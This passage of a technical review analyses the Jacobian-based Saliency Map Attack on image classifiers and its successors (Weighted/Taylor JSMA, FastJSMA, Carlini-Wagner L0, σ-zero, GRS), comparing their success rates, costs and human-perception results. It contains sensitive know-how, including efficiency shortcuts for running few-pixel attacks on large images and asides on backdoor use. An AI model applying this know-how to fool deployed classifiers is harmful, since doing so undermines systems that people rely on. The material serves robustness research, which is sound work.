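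The class probabilities tracked during the attack showed that difficult pairs needed more changes before the network dropped the original label. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for all pairs. The paper connects this with the network's greater confidence in some classes. That explains why some digits are hard to turn into others, but less clearly why other digits are hard to turn into a 1 or a 7. A plausible explanation is that brightening pixels can only add ink, and it is easier to turn a 1 into an 8 by adding strokes than to turn an 8 into a 1.

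A single success rate depends on the distortion limit, so Papernot and colleagues defined a hardness measure that covers several limits. For original class *s* and target class *t*, it is

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε the average distortion at that success rate. On a graph with success on the horizontal axis and distortion on the vertical axis, H is the area under the curve. They estimated it from nine distortion limits between 0.3% and 38.3%, or between 2 and 300 pixels, with 9,000 attempts at each. Between neighbouring limits, they multiplied the increase in success by the average of the two distortions, and then added up the results.

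Three invented class pairs, each attacked at three limits, show how the calculation works:

| Class pair | Success at each limit | Average distortion at each limit | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 60%, 90% | 1%, 3%, 5% | 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0 |
| B | 10%, 40%, 90% | 1%, 4%, 8% | 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.75 |
| C | 5%, 8%, 10% | 1%, 5%, 12% | 0.03 × 3 + 0.02 × 8.5 = 0.26 |

The measure correctly rates B as harder than A, because B needs more distortion to reach the same success rate. But it rates C as the easiest, although the attack almost always fails there. The area covers only the success rates the attack reached, and the rate for C never exceeds 10%. This flaw matters little on MNIST, where most attempts succeed, but it could mislead a defender whose network resists the attack for some class pairs.

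Hardness describes class pairs that someone has already attacked thousands of times. Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict difficulty beforehand, ideally for a single image. They tried several complicated estimates, including some based on second derivatives, and found that a simple count was accurate enough. They call it the adversarial distance of image X from target *t*:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a score above zero) / (total number of features).

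An attacker or defender can compute the adversarial distance from the first saliency map alone, before changing any pixels. If 196 of 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is 1 − 196/784 = 0.75. If only 39 do, it is 0.95, and the attack should be harder because few pixels are useful. In their experiment, Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels because JSMA chooses pixels in pairs.

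The count doesn't reflect how high the scores are. An image with a few very influential pixels can be easy to attack even if its distance is close to 1, and one with hundreds of barely useful pixels can be hard to attack despite a low distance. On average, though, the distance seems to track hardness. Papernot and colleagues computed it for 1,000 images, averaged it by class pair, and found a pattern resembling the one for hardness. They compared the two patterns visually, without giving a correlation, and didn't check whether an individual image's distance predicts how many of its pixels must be changed.

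They also suggested measuring a network's robustness by its smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets, so a single vulnerable image-target pair would determine the rating. They didn't compare networks on this measure, and they left to future work whether to replace the minimum with another operator, such as an average.

### What people made of the altered digits

An adversarial digit should fool the network while a person still reads it correctly. To test whether people could still read the digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked each participant whether the images were digits and, if so, which ones. The groups they list for the separate conditions add up to 461, so some people presumably took part in more than one condition.

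| Images | Participants | Number of images | Digit read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels turned white | 184, shared with the next row | 1,707, shared with the next row | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels turned white | see above | see above | 71% |
| Step θ varied between −1 and +1 | 203 | 5,355 | 95% |

The cut-off of 14.29% corresponds to the maximum of 112 pixels that JSMA could change in the main experiment. Nearly all the digits that fooled the network should therefore have remained readable to most people. Still, people's error rate rose from 4.7% on unaltered digits to about 10%, so some of the altered images confused people as well as the network.

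Papernot and colleagues grouped all images with more than 14.29% distortion into one band, which ran up to 100%, so the drop to 71% doesn't prove that legibility falls sharply at 14.29%. An image with 120 white pixels counted the same as one that was mostly white, and the mostly white images alone could have lowered the average.

People read the altered digits about as well as the originals when the step θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, but their accuracy fell to 90.5% at −1 and 90% at +1. The setting that changes the fewest pixels therefore makes the digits slightly harder to read.

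Papernot and colleagues only asked people to read the digit, which doesn't support their conclusion that humans cannot perceive the changes. Someone can recognise a 4 covered in white dots and still see that the image has been altered. A test of whether people notice the changes would resemble *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which participants rate real and adversarial photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

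The percentage of changed pixels can't replace such a test. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study of a family of pixel distances, including L0, L2 and L∞, and none of them matched human perception.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, challenged the claim about perception more directly. They showed people 100 of the altered digits produced by Papernot and colleagues and asked them to guess which wrong digit the machine had assigned to each. 89% of the 164 participants included in the analysis matched the machine's answer more often than chance. They could hardly have done this without noticing something in the altered pixels.

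The 89% includes anyone who beat chance, even by a single answer, so it makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people agreed with the machine on these digits only 16% of the time on average, compared with 11.11% for guessing among nine digits. People can see the changes, but to them most altered digits look little like their targets.

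### Starting from an empty image

Papernot and colleagues also ran JSMA on a completely black image, once for each of the ten target classes. Because the starting image contained no digit, every white pixel in the result came from the saliency map. They could clearly recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5.

The score ignores a pixel's position, so the recognisable shapes must have come from what the network had learned about where each digit has ink. Papernot and colleagues took these shapes as a sign that their maps find features relevant to a class. The shapes are also early evidence for the later idea that such a map can pick out meaningful areas of an image.

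However, the evidence is limited. The images for the other six classes weren't clearly recognisable as digits, although the network classified them as the target digits too, so a pattern can produce the target classification without covering the areas a person would expect. Papernot and colleagues judged the images themselves and didn't compare them with the results of a simpler method, such as following the target's gradient. The shapes also emerged over many rounds, with a new map computed each time to account for the pixels already drawn. A backdoor attacker who computes one map on an ordinary image can't assume that its highest scores will outline an area in the same way.

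## What the computation costs and how later versions change it

Each round of JSMA has two computationally intensive steps, calculating the derivatives and searching for the best pair of pixels. The time needed for the derivatives depends on the network and, in many programs, on the number of classes. The search time depends on the size of the image and grows much faster.

### Counting the pairs

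An image with *M* features has M(M − 1)/2 pairs. A colour image has three features per pixel.

| Image | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale digit, 28 by 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| Colour image, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |

The largest image has 192 times as many features as the digit but about 37,000 times as many pairs of features, and JSMA searches these pairs again in every round.

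A program can go through the pairs one at a time and keep only the best so far, which takes little memory but a lot of time. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma*, from a library of attacks and defences, instead builds a table with a row and a column for every feature. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that table would have about 22.7 billion entries and fill 91 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The score needs two such tables, one for α and one for β.

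This probably explains a failure reported in *FastJSMA*, where JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet photographs with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The paper attributes the failure mainly to the full Jacobian, but for one image and 1,000 classes the Jacobian has 150.5 million entries and takes up only 0.6 gigabytes.

An attacker can avoid much of the pair search by first discarding every pixel for which two other pixels each raise the target faster and lower the other classes faster. Such a pixel can't belong to the best pair, because swapping in one of those two would always increase the score. If the map uses softmax probabilities, the pair search is unnecessary. In that case β = −α, so a pair's score is (αₚ + α_q)², and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest α.

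### Two gradients are enough

The Jacobian has one row per class, and each backward pass through the network produces one row, so computing the full Jacobian takes ten passes for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. The attack library adversarial-attacks-pytorch runs one backward pass per class, but then uses only the target class's row and the sum of the other rows.

That sum doesn't require separate rows, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

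Σₖ≠ₜ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ = ∂(Σₖ≠ₜ Zₖ)/∂xᵢ.

A targeted map doesn't require the full Jacobian. The attacker can add up the other classes' logits and then differentiate the total. One backward pass for the target's logit and one for this total give every α and β, whether the network has ten classes or 1,000. With softmax probabilities, one pass is enough because β equals −α.

The usual estimate of the total computation contains a similar avoidable factor. *FastJSMA* gives the number of steps in JSMA as O(M² × N), where *M* is the number of features and *N* is the number of classes. The factor of *N* applies only if a program adds up the non-target classes again for every pair of features. If it adds them up once per feature, the number of steps grows as M² + M × N. For a 32 by 32 colour image and 100 classes, that means about 300,000 additions and 4.7 million pairs, instead of about 470 million steps.

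Some software computes less than the formula requires. On GitHub, a user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox pointed out that its version of JSMA picks features using only the target class's gradient and leaves out the other classes. The reply was that the missing terms may be negligible in many applications and would be complicated to add. The omission changes how features are ranked when the gradients are taken on logits, but not when they are taken on probabilities. Two papers that both report a running time for "JSMA" may have timed different computations.

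Using the map only to rank the regions of a photograph takes little computation because it doesn't require a pair search. Mapping 1,000 photographs takes 2,000 backward passes, while training a network on ImageNet takes more than a million per epoch.

### Attacks without a chosen target

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. An attacker who would accept any wrong label must guess which target is easiest or try them all. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, by Wiyatno and Xu, removes both requirements in two steps.

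Their non-targeted JSMA pushes the image away from its current class. It uses the original map for lowering pixel values, with the current class in place of the target, but brightens the highest-scoring pair of pixels instead of darkening them. This lowers the current class's output and raises the combined output of the other classes. The attack stops as soon as the label changes.

Maximal JSMA also removes the need to choose in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. In each round it scores every pixel pair for every class, including the current one, and takes the highest score overall. The signs of α and β then determine which way to change the pair. The attack records past changes to prevent later rounds from reversing them. It needs the whole Jacobian because it considers every class as a possible target.

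These are the average numbers of features changed at full step size, on networks that Wiyatno and Xu had retrained on the softmax outputs of an earlier network:

| Attack, brightening unless stated | MNIST, softmax | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, easiest of nine targets | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
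| Maximal JSMA, either direction | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

On softmax outputs, non-targeted JSMA changes one more feature on MNIST and three more on CIFAR-10 than targeted JSMA does with the easiest target. The extra changes are worthwhile because the non-targeted version runs one attack per image, while finding the easiest target takes nine. Maximal JSMA's extra freedom doesn't always lead to a smaller change. It changes the fewest features on MNIST but more than the other two versions on CIFAR-10 with softmax outputs, presumably because a greedy search can pick a high-scoring pair of features that doesn't lead to a misclassification.

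The gap is more surprising on logits, where non-targeted JSMA changes 20.0 features on MNIST, less than half as many as JSMA with the easiest target. This is probably because the current label's logit, which has to fall for the attack to succeed, is a separate factor in the non-targeted map but only one of nine equally weighted terms in the targeted map.

### Weighting by probability and by room to move

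Combey and colleagues changed the score to account for how probable each non-target class is and how much a pixel's value can still increase, both of which the original logit map leaves out.

Weighted JSMA multiplies each non-target derivative by that class's current probability Fₖ:

βᵂᵢ = Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ.

The rest of the formula stays the same. The score is αᵢ × |βᵂᵢ|, or zero if αᵢ is negative or βᵂᵢ is positive. The derivative of log Fₜ equals (1 − Fₜ)αᵢ − βᵂᵢ, so a small enough increase in any pixel with a positive score now raises the target's probability. The map still needs only two backward passes because, with the probabilities held fixed, βᵂ is the gradient of one weighted sum of logits.

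Taylor JSMA also multiplies both factors by the pixel's remaining room, which is 1 − xᵢ when white is 1:

αᵀᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) αᵢ and βᵀᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) βᵂᵢ.

Each factor then estimates the total change from turning the pixel fully white, whereas the original score uses the rate of change. The name comes from the Taylor series, whose linear term has this form.

Combey and colleagues motivate the weights with an image whose current label has a probability of 0.50, the target 0.49 and a third class 0.01. Two invented pixels show what happens:

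| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the target's logit, per unit | +1 | +1 |
| Change in the current label's logit | −1 | 0 |
| Change in the third class's logit | 0 | −4 |
| JSMA score | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Weighted score | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 |
| Taylor score, if A is at 0.9 and B at 0 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 |

JSMA picks B, which mostly lowers the probability of a class that the model would not have predicted anyway. Weighted JSMA picks A, which is the better choice because A raises log Fₜ at a rate of 1.01, compared with 0.55 for B. But if A is already at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, for a total gain of about 0.10, compared with 0.55 for B. In that case, Taylor JSMA picks B.

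In targeted attacks on correctly classified test images, with at most 56 rounds, both changes helped:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The feature counts include only successful attacks. The new versions succeed on more images, presumably including harder ones, and still change fewer features on average, so the improvement is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

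JSMA's 87.34% success rate is almost ten points below the original 97.10%, although both experiments attacked LeNet-style digit classifiers under the same limit. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to the network. When they trained another one, with 98.94% test accuracy instead of 99.49%, JSMA's success rate rose about nine points, to 96.7% on 1,000 test images. Weighted and Taylor JSMA exceeded 99.5%, so their advantage over JSMA shrank from about ten points to about three.

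The new maps also saved time, but processing images in batches saved far more. Attacking the first 1,000 MNIST test images one by one took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with Weighted JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. Processing 1,000 images at once took about 250 seconds with all three. Batching therefore made JSMA about sixteen times faster, while switching to Taylor JSMA without batching made the attack 1.4 times faster. The batched times were about the same for all three maps because a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

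Another of their comparisons shows that a speed-up is hard to attribute to the score. On 1,000 traffic-sign photographs, non-targeted JSMA took 3,604 seconds and a non-targeted Taylor version took 660. If failed attacks used all 56 rounds, the reported success rates and feature counts imply that JSMA needed only about one and a half times as many rounds. The rest of the fivefold difference must come from the time per round, even though the Taylor map needs only a few more multiplications than JSMA's. Combey and colleagues had to write their own version of non-targeted JSMA because no public code existed, so the programming may well explain the slower rounds.

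They also tested how well attacks transfer from a surrogate trained on labels that a traffic-sign network returned. With 5% of the features changed, the Taylor version on logits fooled the surrogate 99.9% of the time and the traffic-sign network 77.9% of the time. With 1% changed, the rates were 78.6% and 48.2%. Attacks based on a similar model's saliency map can therefore still often fool the victim, but they work substantially less often than on the surrogate, even when the victim labelled the surrogate's training data.

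Combey and colleagues concede that their attacks, like JSMA, don't scale to large datasets.

### FastJSMA's surrogate gradients

Scale is the main concern of *FastJSMA*, in which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace the Jacobian with two gradients of a loss. The attack is untargeted. Let *c* be the label the network currently gives the image, and fₖ the output for class *k*. The attack invents two sets of desired outputs, which the paper calls virtual labels:

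- For the suppression gradient g⁻, the desired output for *c* is 1 lower than the current one. If the attack is trying out a candidate class *a*, the desired output for *a* is √N higher. The others stay as they are.
- For the excitation gradient g⁺, the desired output for *c* is again 1 lower, and the desired output for every other class is 1 higher.

Each gradient is the derivative, with respect to the pixels, of a loss that compares the current outputs with the desired ones. The paper never defines this loss. Squared error would fit, because its derivative weights each class by the difference between the current and the desired output. With the usual factor of one half, and the virtual labels held fixed, the gradients become

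g⁻ = ∇f_c − √N ∇fₐ,

g⁺ = ∇f_c − Σₖ≠c ∇fₖ.

Here ∇f is the gradient of one output. On this reading, g⁺ combines the same two quantities as the non-targeted JSMA map, but subtracts one from the other instead of multiplying them. An attacker wants to reduce the loss, so they would brighten pixels with strongly negative values.

The attack divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies the suppression part by the number of classes, and adds the two:

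G = g⁺ / mean|g⁺| + N × g⁻ / mean|g⁻|.

A threshold then removes pixels with low saliency. The paper gives no formula for the threshold and reports no run without it. Removing low-ranked pixels can't change which pixel ranks highest, so the threshold probably contributes little to the attack's success.

The last component is class probing. The attack takes the most probable classes after the current one and runs once with each as the candidate *a*, stopping at the first success. If every candidate fails, it runs once more without a candidate. The number of candidates is supposed to be √N for N classes, which gives 10 for 100 classes and 32 for 1,000. For CIFAR-10 the square root is about 3, but the team set the number to 10, which is enough to try all nine other classes.

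### What the score adds over random pixels

The FastJSMA experiments include a control that the original JSMA experiments lacked, an attack that changes randomly chosen pixels. All attacks were untargeted and ran against ResNet18, a common image network. They changed 8 pixels on the small images and 196 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Microseconds per image | L2 distance |
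|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 3 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Untargeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 | 1.24 |
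| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 8 | 7.78 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 | 9.19 |

On CIFAR-10, untargeted JSMA succeeds almost six times as often as changing random pixels, while altering the image by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the Jacobian score finds pixels that affect a trained network's output. The success rates are much lower than in the original digit experiments, which allowed up to 112 changed pixels.

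The comparison between FastJSMA and random pixels is less fair, because FastJSMA may get ten tries per image. If every random try had an independent 7.55% chance, ten tries would succeed 54% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since repeated tries would fool the classifier on the same fragile images, but the paper doesn't report it. In a fairer sensitivity test with only one candidate class, FastJSMA succeeded 35.2% of the time. This is still far above the random rate but well below untargeted JSMA's 43.79%, so FastJSMA seems to match JSMA's success by retrying rather than by having an equally good map.

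The two ImageNet rows, at 54.89% against 2.97%, are the strongest evidence for using gradients on large images. The paper gives both 8 and 196 pixels as about 0.78% of the image. That is right for the small images, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%, so the ImageNet attack used half the stated share.

### Whether FastJSMA is the same attack

*FastJSMA* describes its method correctly as an approximation, but elsewhere calls its formulation "mathematically equivalent" to JSMA's score. JSMA multiplies two effects and rejects pixels whose signs are wrong, while FastJSMA adds two normalised gradients and doesn't reject pixels because of their signs. In the earlier example, two pixels have product scores of 25 and 9, but adding the sizes of their effects gives 10 for both, so the two methods can't be equivalent.

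Multiplying by *N* takes the map further from the original, because it gives g⁻ ten times the weight of g⁺ on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times the weight on ImageNet. The ImageNet attack therefore follows the suppression gradient almost exclusively. If the outputs are probabilities and the loss is squared error, g⁺ reduces to 2∇f_c, so it contains no separate information about the other classes.

The team tested each gradient separately on CIFAR-10. The complete attack succeeded 43.98% of the time, g⁻ alone 35.75% and g⁺ alone 30.66%. They conclude that lowering the current class matters more than raising the others. The experiment can't show this, because the candidate class enters only g⁻, so the run with g⁺ alone doesn't benefit from probing. And if the loss is squared error, raising the candidate has a weight of √10, or about 3.2, in g⁻, the suppression gradient, while lowering the current class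 has a weight of 1. Removing g⁺ also lowers the success rate by about eight points, which is odd because g⁺ supplies only about one eleventh of the total weight.

The versions with one gradient took 432 and 443 microseconds, longer than the complete attack's 339, although they should need less computation. They probably took longer because they fail more often and so work through more candidates.

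### How much of the speed-up is real

Based on the reported times, FastJSMA is 34.7 times as fast as untargeted JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81.4 times as fast on CIFAR-100. It is about 25 and 68 times as fast, respectively, as Weighted JSMA, which succeeds more often on both datasets.

These ratios depend heavily on how the team programmed the older attacks. JSMA takes 11,769 microseconds on CIFAR-10 and 61,166 on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but ten times as many classes. A well-written version would need only two gradients and search the same number of pairs on both datasets. If the time grows linearly with the number of classes, each class adds about 550 microseconds and everything else takes about 6,300. With two gradients instead of 100, the CIFAR-100 attack would then take about 7,400 microseconds, and FastJSMA's advantage would fall from 81 times to about 10. Two measurements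 can't support a precise estimate, but they suggest that most of the advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from an inefficient baseline. With softmax outputs, JSMA wouldn't need the pair search either, which should narrow the gap further.

FastJSMA's measured times don't follow its claimed complexity of O(M√N) either. From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, the number of features rises 49-fold and √N about threefold, so the formula predicts an increase of roughly 155 times. The measured increase is 10.5 times, even though the ImageNet attack also changes far more pixels. Graphics cards process many numbers in parallel, so running times on them are often a poor test of such formulas. Combey and colleagues found that batch size also affects running time, and the FastJSMA paper doesn't report batch size.

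The team also varied the number of changed pixels from 2 to 50, and success rose from 26.0% to 69.5%. The paper states that FastJSMA changes one pixel per iteration. If it computed new gradients each time, a failed attack with 50 pixels would need 25 times as many gradient computations as one with 2. But the average time rose by less than a third, from 318 to 411 microseconds. Either fixed overheads account for most of the measured time or the attack takes many pixels from a single map. The paper doesn't establish which, but the second would matter for backdoors, where an attacker may have only one map to work from.

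A gradient-based attack on a few pixels still runs on ImageNet photographs in about 8 milliseconds each. For these reasons, though, the result isn't evidence about JSMA's exact score at that scale. It also doesn't directly help someone who needs a particular target class, as most backdoor attackers do. Fixing the candidate *a* to the desired class is an obvious adaptation, but the team didn't test it and stresses that probing doesn't make the attack targeted.

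### Use since then

No one appears to have published an independent replication of FastJSMA's results. *Season* (2026), which proposes a way to craft images that fool other models, mentions in its review of earlier work that FastJSMA needs less computation. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists Maximal JSMA, an older version, among the standard gradient-based attacks.

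Computation time matters less outside image recognition. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies JSMA to data from industrial equipment, changing the single feature with the highest score in each round. A system with 50 sensor readings would have only 1,225 pairs, so even checking every pair would be quick.

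## Comparison with other few-pixel attacks and with defences

JSMA starts with the original image and changes two pixels at a time. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts by allowing every pixel to change, then freezes pixels one by one until it can no longer reach the target class.

### Freezing pixels instead of adding them

Each round has two steps. First, the attacker looks for a small change δ that produces the target class using only the pixels that may still change. Gradient descent does this by minimising

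‖δ‖² + c × max(highest other logit − target logit, 0).

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second falls to zero once the target has the highest logit, and *c* sets the balance between them. The attacker starts with a very small *c* and doubles it until the search succeeds. Because the search adjusts all the permitted pixels together over many small steps, it can reverse an early change that proves useless, which JSMA can't do.

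In the second step, the attacker estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the size of its change by the derivative of the second term at the altered image. The attacker then freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value. Suppose one pixel changed by 0.6 where the derivative is 0.1, and another changed by 0.2 where it is 1. Their contributions are 0.06 and 0.2, so the attacker freezes the first, although it changed three times as much. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, they changed about 1.5 times as many pixels overall.

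The rounds continue until the search fails. The method is still greedy in one respect, because it never unfreezes a pixel. A smaller set of pixels may therefore exist.

Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with JSMA on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran JSMA on the logits and on the softmax outputs, and counted an attack as successful however many pixels it changed. These are the average numbers of changes:

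| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on softmax outputs | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack had a 100% success rate, except that JSMA on logits succeeded in 98% of cases for the hardest MNIST target. For a random target, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the L0 attack on MNIST and over four times as many on CIFAR-10, so the sets of pixels it chooses are far from the smallest that work.

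*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* reports a clear advantage for the softmax version of JSMA over the logit version, but this doesn't hold for every network. The softmax version changed fewer pixels than the logit version on MNIST, but almost twice as many on CIFAR-10 with a random target.

The extra pixels may also explain why the digits JSMA drew on a black image were recognisable. When Carlini and Wagner repeated that experiment with their own attack, none of the digits were recognisable. Their network already classified the black image as a 1, so targeting a 1 required no change.

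### Where JSMA did not scale

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded. It changed 48 pixels on average when any wrong label counted as success, 410 for a random target label, and 5,200 for the least likely label. Their images had 89,401 pixels, so 410 is about 0.5% of an image. They list JSMA's success rate as 0%, but they never completed a run, because searching all pairs of the 268,203 colour values would have taken about 69 billion operations per round.

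They add that success "falls off dramatically" without the pair search. That is a problem for the logit version, but the softmax version doesn't need the search. The 0% success rate therefore reflects how much computation one implementation needs, and is little evidence of whether a saliency map can find useful pixels in a photograph.

JSMA's advantage was speed. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack took two to ten times as long on the smaller images as the CleverHans version of JSMA, which they had made 50 times faster. They did not publish exact times because they had parallelised some attacks and not others.

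### Attacks since 2024

More recent attacks have moved further from the saliency map. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, made the number of changed features something that gradient descent can reduce. A count has no useful derivative, since it stays constant until a feature returns exactly to its original value. They replace it with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the true count but falls smoothly as small changes shrink. After each step, the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the altered image fools the network and lowers it when the image doesn't. Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and report that it beat all its competitors on success, number of changed features and efficiency.

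Several other groups treat the problem as optimisation. Heshmati and colleagues also use a smoothed count, and prove that their attack converges to a stationary point under mild conditions. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ₀-sparse optimization problems* (2025) reports an average of about 11 changed pixels on 100 MNIST digits, compared with 17 and 29 for two alternative solvers. The average of 11 is in the same range as Carlini and Wagner's results from eight years earlier, though they used a different network.

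The most useful recent comparison is *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which runs several attacks on the same models with the same pixel budget. It introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which starts with a random set of changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. GRS picks the new pixels at random, favouring those with high gradient scores, and sets each one to an extreme colour according to the sign of the gradient. It keeps a swap only if the loss improves.

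Sparse-RS makes similar swaps without using gradients. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step, even those that don't help. PGD₀ takes a gradient step on the whole image, then keeps the changes to only the permitted number of pixels. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, by gradient saliency on the original image, and sets them one at a time in that order.

The table gives the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

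| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard model, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10, trained against small changes everywhere, 20 pixels | CIFAR-10, trained against few-pixel changes, 20 pixels | ImageNet, standard model, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | 6.0 | 4.6 | 58.0 | 3.3 |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8 | 7.2 | 61.4 | 5.3 |
| Sparse-PGD, better of two versions | 8.7 | 9.4 | 80.5 | 3.7 |
| σ-zero | 26.7 | 23.3 | 85.8 | 5.7 |
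| PGD₀ | 23.5 | 23.7 | 85.1 | 48.2 |
| GreedyPixel | 61.1 | 49.3 | 83.3 | 42.2 |

The comparison may understate σ-zero's performance, because Cinà and colleagues designed it to find the smallest change for each image rather than to succeed within a fixed budget. They also let it alter each colour value separately.

Of the attacks compared here, GreedyPixel comes closest to picking every pixel from the first saliency map, so its results matter most to anyone who has only one map. On the standard models, it leaves around ten times as many images correctly classified as GRS does. GreedyPixel doesn't use JSMA's score, and it differs from GRS in more than its fixed order, so the gap can't be attributed to the order alone. But the gap does suggest that a ranking computed on the unaltered image quickly goes out of date.

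On CIFAR-10, GRS takes 0.14 to 0.17 seconds per image, about a quarter of the time it takes to run Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD. FastJSMA is reportedly hundreds of times faster, but succeeded on only 44% of images with eight pixels. Neither of the two newer studies includes JSMA in its comparison, so Carlini and Wagner's table remains the best direct evidence of how much worse JSMA performs than an optimisation-based attack.

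### How reliable the gradient's ranking is

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tests the assumption that JSMA depends on, that a pixel's derivative predicts what happens when the pixel changes completely. The test pauses an attack partway, tries individual pixel changes, and compares the true effect of each with the predicted effect. It predicts the change in the true class's lead over its strongest rival, so its score is related to JSMA's but uses a different formula.

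After up to 1,000 steps, the ranking of pixels to add was almost uninformative on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.12 between predicted and actual effects. On two of the adversarially trained models, changing the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels increased the true class's lead by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, although the gradient predicted a decrease of 0.07 to 0.08. The network was least linear in the pixels with the steepest gradients, so an attack that always takes the top pixel, as JSMA does, would be especially prone to this error.

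Ranking the pixels to *remove* worked much better, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 on four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 0.43 on the standard one. The removal score multiplies a pixel's derivative by the size of its change, and Carlini and Wagner use the same product to choose which pixel to freeze. This may partly explain why freezing pixels works better than adding them. On CIFAR-10, though, the removal score was weakly informative for more than half the models.

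These measurements come from a long search that had already found the easy improvements, whereas JSMA usually stops after a few dozen rounds. The gradient helped more early in the search. In the first 100 steps on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, swaps guided by the gradient improved the attack 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as blind swaps with random colours.

Over a full run of 10,000 steps, most of that advantage disappeared. Choosing pixels uniformly at random, with everything else unchanged, left only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images correctly classified. Accepting every swap without checking the loss left 11.5 to 29.2 points more. A good ranking therefore matters most to an attacker who gets few attempts. Over thousands of attempts, checking the result of each swap helps far more than ranking the pixels.

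### The map as one interchangeable part

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) try to isolate such contributions across many attacks by breaking well-known attacks into parts and recombining the parts in every possible way. The parts include four loss functions, three saliency-map options, three distance measures, four optimisers and two optional features. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

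One map option is based on JSMA, another comes from an attack called DeepFool, and a third uses no map and leaves the gradient unchanged. Each option appears in 192 attacks, so every attack with the JSMA map has a counterpart that differs only in having no map. Comparing these pairs isolates the map's effect much better than comparing JSMA with an attack that also uses a different loss and optimiser.

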